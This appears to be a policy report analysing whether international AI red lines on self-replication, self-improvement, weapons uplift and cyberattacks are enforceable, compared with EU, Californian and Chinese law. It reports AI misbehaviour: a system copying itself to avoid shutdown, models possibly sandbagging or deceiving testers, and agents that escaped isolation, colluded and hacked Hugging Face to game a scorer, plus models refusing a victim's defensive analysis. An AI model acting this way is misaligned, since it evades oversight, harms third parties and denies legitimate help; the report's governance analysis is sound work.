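Even a narrower question can be hard to answer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The estimates varied this much even though METR had far more access than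 a foreign government could expect.

People can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a written threshold. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a level of capability showing that a model may be near a red line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

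Power seeking and deception are even further from having an agreed measure. An agent that asks for more computing power to finish a job increases its power, and somebody has to decide whether it does so "unduly". The red line on deception does not define how often counts as "consistently", and a system that deceives its testers well enough will pass the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a search through more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. The institute found none, but it acknowledges that its monitors may have missed some and that its detection methods did worse on a more complex task.

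### How researchers have tested replication

The two systems in the first Fudan University study ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, open models that anyone could download, each with about 70 billion parameters (a measure of model size). In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 systems and found that 11 could copy themselves.

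Each model ran inside the same software, which let it enter commands and see the results. In each of the model's ten trials, the researchers asked it to replicate itself without telling it how, and did not intervene. They counted a trial as a success if a separate copy with the same functions was running and answering requests on a target machine, which they simulated on their own server.

Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded once in ten trials, so its true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45% (at 95% confidence). But that one success shows that replication is possible, and a model of that size can run on a personal computer.

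OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, generally stronger models on parts of the replication process and found that they could complete only a few of them. Pan and colleagues at Fudan object that the companies did not publish enough about the software around their models for others to repeat the tests. But the Fudan team also altered that kind of software, by prompting each model to plan three steps ahead, so part of the difference in results may come from the set-up. The team mainly tested open models because an agent built on a company's private model cannot take the weights with it, so its "copy" would stop working when the company switched off the server.

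A more awkward problem with applying the Fudan result to the red line is that a person had asked for every copy in the main experiment. Because the researchers had approved the copying, none of the 11 systems crossed the Beijing line if human approval is enough, but all 11 did if a copy also needs human assistance. The team also built a scenario closer to what the signatories feared, in which a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself without being asked.

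The UK institute's benchmark, RepliBench, instead measures the skills a system would need to replicate across the internet: obtaining its weights, obtaining computing power, copying itself there and staying there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of 11 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones.

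To escape in practice, a system would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, if it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The tests are also simpler than the real tasks. The UK AI Security Institute therefore judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

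This is compatible with the Fudan result, because the Fudan systems copied themselves onto a machine already set up for them, while the institute asked whether a model could complete the whole process of copying itself. The Beijing signatories did not specify which of these they meant. An official who consulted both teams after an incident could therefore hear from the Fudan team that AI systems had crossed the line long ago, and from the institute that no model was likely to cross it soon.

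Two later experiments did not ask agents to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) both describe giving agents ordinary work in a realistic computer cluster, such as keeping a service running under heavy load, and recording whether they started copies of themselves. This is a better test of copying without approval. But human engineers also start more copies of a program when load is heavy, so an agent that does this may be doing its job. Researchers would need to know what the agent had permission to do before calling the copying a violation.

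*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a usable scale. It grades models separately on how well they replicate and how well the copies persist. It reports significant obstacles to persistent replication, including models losing track of earlier context. A treaty could in principle set its limit at one of these grades.

All these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. Its best models could complete tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 and 12-hour tasks a year later. The later stages of replication consist of long tasks with many obstacles.

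### More specific proposals

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) try to make the Beijing wording more precise, starting from the point that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. The 13 authors work at Western and Chinese institutions and include two members of the Fudan replication team. Their proposals came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

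They define two thresholds. A company reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This is specific enough to test. In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with the company's Mythos Preview model compared with having no AI at all, and the median answer was about four times as much. If that is right, taking the AI away would cut their output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff would cut it by roughly half. The company is over the threshold if the true multiple is above two. Anthropic thinks it was somewhat below four, and people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the staff would have to have overestimated by a factor of two for the company to be under the threshold.

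The paper recommends that by that point developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that badly misuse computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run. Such a run is much easier to look for than an "improvement".

At Threshold Two, a more extreme condition, AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power used to train the leading models. "Catastrophic" here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before then, developers should be ready to report such risks quickly to their home governments and to protect their software from theft, including by the AI systems themselves.

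Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", so they are not tripwires, which are conditions agreed in advance that trigger a set response. They also warned in April 2025 that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If Anthropic staff's estimates are roughly right, the company passed Threshold One within a year of that warning.

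Bodkin and colleagues turn the demand for understanding into a procedure. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work that depends on it stops until they can. If staff failed to understand one contribution in ten, a sample of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). A three-month pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. No leading laboratory has tried the procedure, and its grading rules are still immature, but it defines "approval" clearly enough for an official to write down.

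Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed a time limit instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it in its own AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

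A wait is easier to check than an ability because officials need little more than two dates, but they would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities. The wait might also achieve little, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Using a published model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Amodei had earlier argued for gaining an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

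*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) raises an objection that is more important for an East–West agreement. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a limit on American development alone would probably not be enough.

### Principle first or definition first?

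The obvious objection to the Beijing wording is that nobody can enforce a red line without knowing where it is. The main reply comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures, including the four founders of IDAIS and OpenAI's chief scientist, have used it to urge governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Governments have not done so, and less than four weeks remain.

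The campaign's website, which carries the French text *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, presents red lines as the minimum on which rival states can agree. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to dialogues between scientists and diplomats. This is slightly circular, since the scientists at Beijing had also left the definitions for later.

One example the organisers give is a ban on developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the ambiguous term "assistance" but adds another, "significantly". It also clearly bans the ability itself. Taken literally, it might cover all 11 systems in the Fudan study, whose models anyone can already download from the internet, so no government could recall them.

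Historical precedent partly supports the reply. The organisers point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, which went further by creating a body to verify compliance. But the second treaty came 22 years after the first. Agreement on a principle can also be weaker than it appears. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas of risk from expert discussions, including loss of control, but notes that there was not full consensus on the specific red lines.

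Precision also has drawbacks. Bodkin and colleagues quote an AI researcher from a 2026 survey who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger of runaway AI progress. For example, a ban on unauthorised training runs would not apply to a laboratory where people authorise every run without reading what they approve. The Geneva experts of 1958 also showed how much trouble a precise number can cause when there is little evidence for it.

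The Shanghai signatories asked for "verifiable" red lines, but self-improvement is also hard to verify, because inspectors would have to look at how a company improves its models, which the company wants to hide. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, and a Chinese inspector would presumably see less.

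Starting with a principle was reasonable in March 2024, when the meeting lasted only two days and the subject was new. Still having only a principle two and a half years later is harder to defend, especially as the signatories wanted the methods ready before the risk arrived. In the weeks after an AI crisis, governments that had agreed on a principle would not need to argue over whether to have a rule, but they would still have to work out its terms.

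The readiness test gives a similar result. In the table, "none" means that an official would have to start from nothing.

| Question | The Beijing line on replication and improvement | Answer | What later work offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Copies, self-improvement and new systems of similar ability; unclear whether skill alone counts | Partial | Unauthorised training runs, from Clymer and colleagues |
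| At what threshold? | No measure of "similar or greater" | None | Replication grades from Raizada and colleagues; a wait of 60–90 days from Amodei |
| Measured how, and with what error? | Developers must prove safety, by a method of their own choosing | None | RepliBench and the Fudan trials, which measure different things |
| Run by whom? | National regulators, with an international audit of each country's rules | Partial | Independent auditors inside companies, from Bodkin and colleagues |
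| What follows a suspicious case? | No procedure for an individual system | None | A halt until staff can explain the work, also from Bodkin and colleagues |
| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | Scientists in their own names | None | One company's voluntary 14-day wait |

An official with a week to draft a rule would make the most progress on copying. The rule could forbid any AI system to move its own weights outside its developer's control without a named person's written approval. Applying it would not require measuring the system's ability, and developers could check their own records for violations, but it would do nothing about models that are already free to download. For self-improvement, the official could most quickly borrow Amodei's wait, but would still have to define which models it applies to.

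## How precise are the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks?

The Beijing red lines on weapons and cyberattacks do not set exact thresholds. The IDAIS signatories did not say how much help with designing a weapon of mass destruction would "substantially increase" someone's ability, or how large the "serious financial losses" from a cyberattack must be. Since then, researchers have measured how much AI helps beginners with biology, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, so both lines can now be tested against real cases.

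### What the weapons line adds to the conventions

States that join the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets similar limits on toxic chemicals and also bans their use as weapons. Under both treaties, a state must not help anyone else obtain such weapons and must stop people under its jurisdiction from making them. Someone who builds a biological weapon with advice from a chatbot is therefore already breaking the law in any country that has carried out its treaty duties.

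Neither convention has a rule for a general-purpose tool that might help someone make a weapon. A company that sells a model to millions of people has not developed a weapon, even if one customer could use the model to design one. The Beijing line would limit the model itself, regardless of what its developer intended and before anyone misused it. It also covers nuclear weapons, which are outside both conventions.

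The wording has some odd gaps. It forbids AI systems from violating the two conventions, but only states can join them, so the signatories presumably meant that no system should help someone else violate them. The "actors" could include governments, which would bar American and Chinese nuclear laboratories from using AI for much of their design work. Making a weapon also takes more than a design. It requires materials and laboratory skill, and AI has so far helped beginners much more with computer work than with laboratory work.

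### How researchers measure uplift

To measure uplift, researchers give the same task to people who can use an AI model and people who can use only the internet, then compare the results. The largest public trial in a real laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 people had only the internet.

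Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that served as proxies for the skills a dangerous project would need. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

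Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. The AI group got further, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

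Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Their 57 novices tackled eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

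This study has a weaker design. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and all participants knew when they had AI. But a fourfold difference is hard to explain by expectation alone. About 90% of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards. Earlier trials had as few as eight to ten participants, but Anthropic's own trials still contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

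The two studies tested models of about the same age, so a regulator could have judged the models' uplift large or negligible depending on the task. If the Beijing red line is about design, the computer-based study is more relevant. According to Tsinghua AIR's copy of their statement, the London signatories of April 2026 reported "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation", as well as help with some steps of laboratory work. A protocol is a plan for an experiment, not a design for a weapon. But if planning counts as design, then Bengio, Yao and Russell, who signed both the Beijing and London texts, reported a breach of their own red line, though they did not describe it as a breach.

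A numerical threshold would be of limited help. Suppose governments defined "substantially" as doubling a novice's chance of success. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not have shown whether a model met that definition, because the range they found includes both no effect and a doubling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Their results also came out six months after the trial ended, when the companies had already released newer models.

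### What developers use as thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a document on how they will manage risks as their models improve, in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several companies released models that year with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Beijing signatories wanted, and lets a company act without waiting for a trial with hundreds of participants.

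The frameworks are more specific than the Beijing text about who receives the help. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic asked whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons. OpenAI's framework of the same year used "meaningful" help to novices as its test, compared with the tools available in 2021. That fixed baseline is useful because, if each model were compared only with last year's, uplift could accumulate without any single model crossing the line. But "significantly" and "meaningful" are no more exact than the Beijing text's "substantially".

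The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, set two thresholds for each danger in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. If a model crosses the "yellow line", an early warning, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. When the laboratory tested leading models in 2025, none crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the testers could not rule out that most of the models were above the yellow line.

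A Chinese laboratory and several American companies had thus reached almost the same conclusion on biology, that they could no longer show their models were safe without extra protection. I think this is better evidence of common ground than the signatures in Beijing, because it came from testing actual models. The reassuring result on cyberattacks did not last.

### What the London signatories asked for

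Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The London meeting opened ten days later. Its signatories forecast that by April 2027 non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities. The term "non-state actors" covered individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The signatories had in mind attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control. They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged.

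The signatories expected biology to follow more slowly. Within two years, AI systems had gone from performing well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting. The signatories feared that AI might soon help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature.

| Area | Measures against cyberattacks | Measures against biological misuse |
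|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Leading countries build their own capacity to test models | The same, for uplift to both experts and novices; authorities get early access, with tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels |
| Release | Governments and developers set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delay, in a legal compact | No release threshold |
| Access | Vetted defenders get models early; developers check users' identity for the most capable models and monitor misuse, with privacy safeguards | Only vetted users get dangerous capabilities and datasets until defences mature; developers train models to refuse and monitor use |
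| Open models | Delay matters most here, because nobody can undo a release | Developers filter dangerous knowledge out of training data; governments help to secure the worst datasets |
| Sharing | Governments and industry exchange signs of attacks and newly found flaws, including between leading countries; developers work with police and Interpol | Companies exchange good practice on safeguards |
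| Defence | Governments protect critical infrastructure urgently and pay for modernising old software, safer programming languages, defensive AI and mathematical proofs that code is correct | Governments require screening of DNA orders, fund safety research and invest in detecting, containing and responding to outbreaks |

The London measures mostly concern people who misuse AI, whereas the Beijing line on cyberattacks concerns systems that attack on their own. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and the agent does the rest, it is unclear whether the attack counts as autonomous under the Beijing line, but the London measures would apply either way.

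But the signatories did not specify any of the thresholds. The biosafety tiers may be their best idea for a regulator, because laboratories already work with four levels and officials understand them. Someone would still have to decide which level each model belongs on.

The English and official Chinese texts also describe the stakes differently. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The proposals don't depend on these figures, but a similar mismatch delayed the scientists at Geneva in 1959, so anyone who turns the London text into an agreement should compare the two versions first.

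The statement by NTI and CACDA, from two months earlier, covers AI more briefly. The two organisations want guardrails on AI tools for biology and joint international assessments of new biological risks, including those that AI creates. They also want experts to write common standards for overseeing research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. They set no threshold for a model. They call for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", but this doesn't need a threshold because a supplier can check an order without knowing whether a chatbot helped to write it.

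Other experts have also set no numerical limits. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) draws on a conference of more than 100 specialists in California in April 2026. It calls for developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release and for humans to keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it describes its principles as an agenda for further work.

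### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It reduced their usual safeguards for the test and launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found ways to leave messages for one another and get onto the internet, and between 9 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data.

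METR sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test scored them. They believed a scorer would check their methods as well as their answers. It did not check their methods, so they could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

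Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, describes an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about actions "that no human directed". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in a test program. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined the attack anyway.

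No person chose the target or approved the attack, so any reasonable definition of autonomy should include this case. However, people had asked these agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, and had deliberately switched off filters that would probably have blocked much of the attack. Some agents also took assignments from other agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings.

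Defining "an AI system" is harder. The agents divided the work, and some ruined their own chances of completing their tasks to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. A regulator who tested one agent at a time might therefore have passed a model that was dangerous in a group of 700.

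It is less clear whether the harm was "serious". The agents reached deep into the company's systems and obtained passwords and keys. But according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. They also read some operational records, but changed no public models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) adds that most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that the agents sent destructive commands to the company's cloud services only as simulations. The agents had also entered four accounts on four other services.

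The existing cost estimate covers only OpenAI's investigation, which used three million hours of computer-chip time. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts this at $4 million to $15 million on the advice of three specialists, though OpenAI may simply have diverted computers from research. The estimate leaves out the more relevant costs to Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. The signatories also did not explain whether "financial losses" include cleanup costs.

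As with the line on copying, the words "should be able to" may make the actual outcome irrelevant. OpenAI's own timeline describes agents with administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. The agents did not delete data or shut down services, but with that much access they presumably could have. They crossed the line if it is read literally, but probably not if only results count.

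Nobody had the job of choosing between these readings. Hugging Face could see the damage but could not identify the attacker. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

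The best evidence was in OpenAI's records, and OpenAI decided who could see them. It invited METR's team in for a total of six days, set the dates they could examine, and could redact anything not already public. The team reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. Assessing the extent of the damage was outside their remit. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

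*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the court will decide whether OpenAI is a "public nuisance" under state law, not whether its agents crossed an international red line. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The US government would then have wanted the transcripts, but nothing in the Beijing statement would have obliged the company to hand them over.

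The incident also exposed a gap in the London measures. The signatories wanted testing before release, but these agents did their damage during a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model. A threshold that applies only at release comes too late to prevent this kind of accident.

Their proposal to give vetted defenders early access looks better. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The company switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. If a list of approved defenders had been agreed beforehand, Hugging Face might not have had to switch.

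The break-in does not confirm the London forecast about actors with minimal capacity, because OpenAI is not such an actor. But OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open ones, to be similarly capable soon.

### The readiness test

| Question | Weapons line | Cyberattack line | What later work offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Partial: help with design or with breaking two treaties; unclear on governments' own programmes | Partial: attacks by a system on its own; unclear on groups of agents | Measures against human misuse, from the London signatories |
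| At what threshold? | None: "substantially" | None: "serious" | Help to novices, in developers' frameworks; yellow and red lines in the Shanghai framework |
| Measured how, and with what error? | None | None | Controlled trials, with wide margins of error |
| Run by whom? | Partial: national regulators, with an international audit | Partial: the same | National testing capacity, from the London signatories |
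| What follows a suspicious case? | None | None | Suspension above a red line, in the Shanghai framework; an investigation by invitation, as at OpenAI |
| Accepted by whom, with what authority? | None: scientists in their own names | None: the same | Companies' voluntary frameworks |

"Serious" would be the easier of the two words to replace, because lawmakers have already set dollar thresholds for similar harm. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes some intrusions more heavily once the victim's losses, including the cost of investigation and repair, reach $5,000 in a year. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face almost certainly caused more than $5,000 in losses but, on the evidence so far, far less than $1 billion. Governments could quickly pick a number between the two, but they would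 also have to agree on who adds up the losses.

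## Could governments enact the registration and safety-case proposals as written?

Governments could not enact either proposal as written. The IDAIS signatories wanted developers to register powerful models and training runs, and to submit safety cases for independent audit, but they did not specify a threshold, agency, deadline or penalty for either requirement. An official could copy most of the missing details for registration from the European Union's AI Act within a few weeks. Safety cases are harder, because nobody yet knows how to provide the level of assurance the Venice signatories asked for.

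### What the signatories left blank

The registration proposal goes back to the Oxford statement of 2023. Its signatories recommended registration for the "creation, sale or use" of models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies (Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). Taken literally, this would have required anyone who ran an open-source model above the threshold on their own computer to register.

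Five months later, the Beijing signatories dropped the reference to users and added training runs. This was an improvement because a government that registers training runs can learn about a model before anyone can use it. IDAIS wanted registration to show governments which leading models exist in their countries and to give them "levers" for keeping dangerous ones from spreading or running. The signatories wanted governments to start immediately, but they did not specify the "certain compute or capability thresholds" for registration or list what a company would have to file.

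The Venice proposal is more detailed, but it also gives no values for its early-warning thresholds. Models below them would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to make a safety case before deployment, and independent auditors would check its claims with access to the developer's staff, systems and records. IDAIS adds that states "could require" experts to approve the case before further training as well. That option would matter for a model that its developer never meant to release, like the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

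### Filling the blanks from existing law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the Beijing signatories wanted. *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). Such a model is classed as posing "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to test it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

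The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk. The filing is short. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, it includes an estimate of the compute and the method behind it.

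These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

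The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that a developer may therefore have no obligations under the act for a model it never releases.

The European Commission seems to take a broader view, since it expects providers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Its *General FAQ* also treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it sells. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. An official who adapted the act after a crisis should probably remove the exemption for very large training runs.

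*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has a higher threshold and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Most of the required contents are basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses.

California's SB 53 requires developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This partly fills a possible gap in the EU's act. But SB 53 does not create a registry, because developers do not have to tell the state that they have started a training run.

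California's first AI safety act does not require audits. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals in the state would have. Large developers need only describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors took part. Huxiu reports that an Illinois law also covers the development of models, and that state regulation now includes annual third-party audits.

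China has required filings since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company that offers the public a service able to influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the services that have filed. This creates a registry of public services. Filing does not depend on training compute, and the measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory could train the country's most powerful model for its own research without filing anything under them.

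| | Beijing statement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Certain" compute or capability | 10^25 operations, or designation | 10^26 operations | A public service able to influence opinion |
| Contents | Blank | Compute estimate and method | Public report on each model; risk summaries from large developers | Security assessment and details of the algorithm |
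| Agency | Blank | European Commission, through its AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general enforces | Cyberspace Administration |
| Deadline | Blank | Two weeks | By release; every three months for internal use | In practice, before launch |
| Heaviest penalty | Blank | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service |
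| Type | Registry | Registry of models for the EU market | Disclosure duty | Registry of public services |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a penalty of up to $600 million (3% of its revenue) in the EU, but up to $1 million per violation (0.005%) in California. An official who wants companies to take a new duty seriously should copy the European penalty.

### A model between the two thresholds

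Anyone who knows how many parameters a language model has and how much text it was trained on can estimate its training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. About two of these process the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is 3.6 times the European threshold but 36% of the Californian one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold, which it would probably know when planning the run. In California, SB 53 would impose no duties on the developer for this model unless it used about 42 trillion tokens.

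The rule gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the same figure from the Commission, which uses this model as one of its own examples.

The result also depends on which training counts. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the developer in the example would cross California's threshold if it used a little over 6.4 × 10^25 more operations on them.

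Under EU guidelines, which do not bind the courts, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore spend 1.1 × 10^25 operations modifying it without taking on a provider's duties, even though that exceeds the threshold for an entire new model. An official who copied the EU's rules would also copy this inconsistency.

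### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

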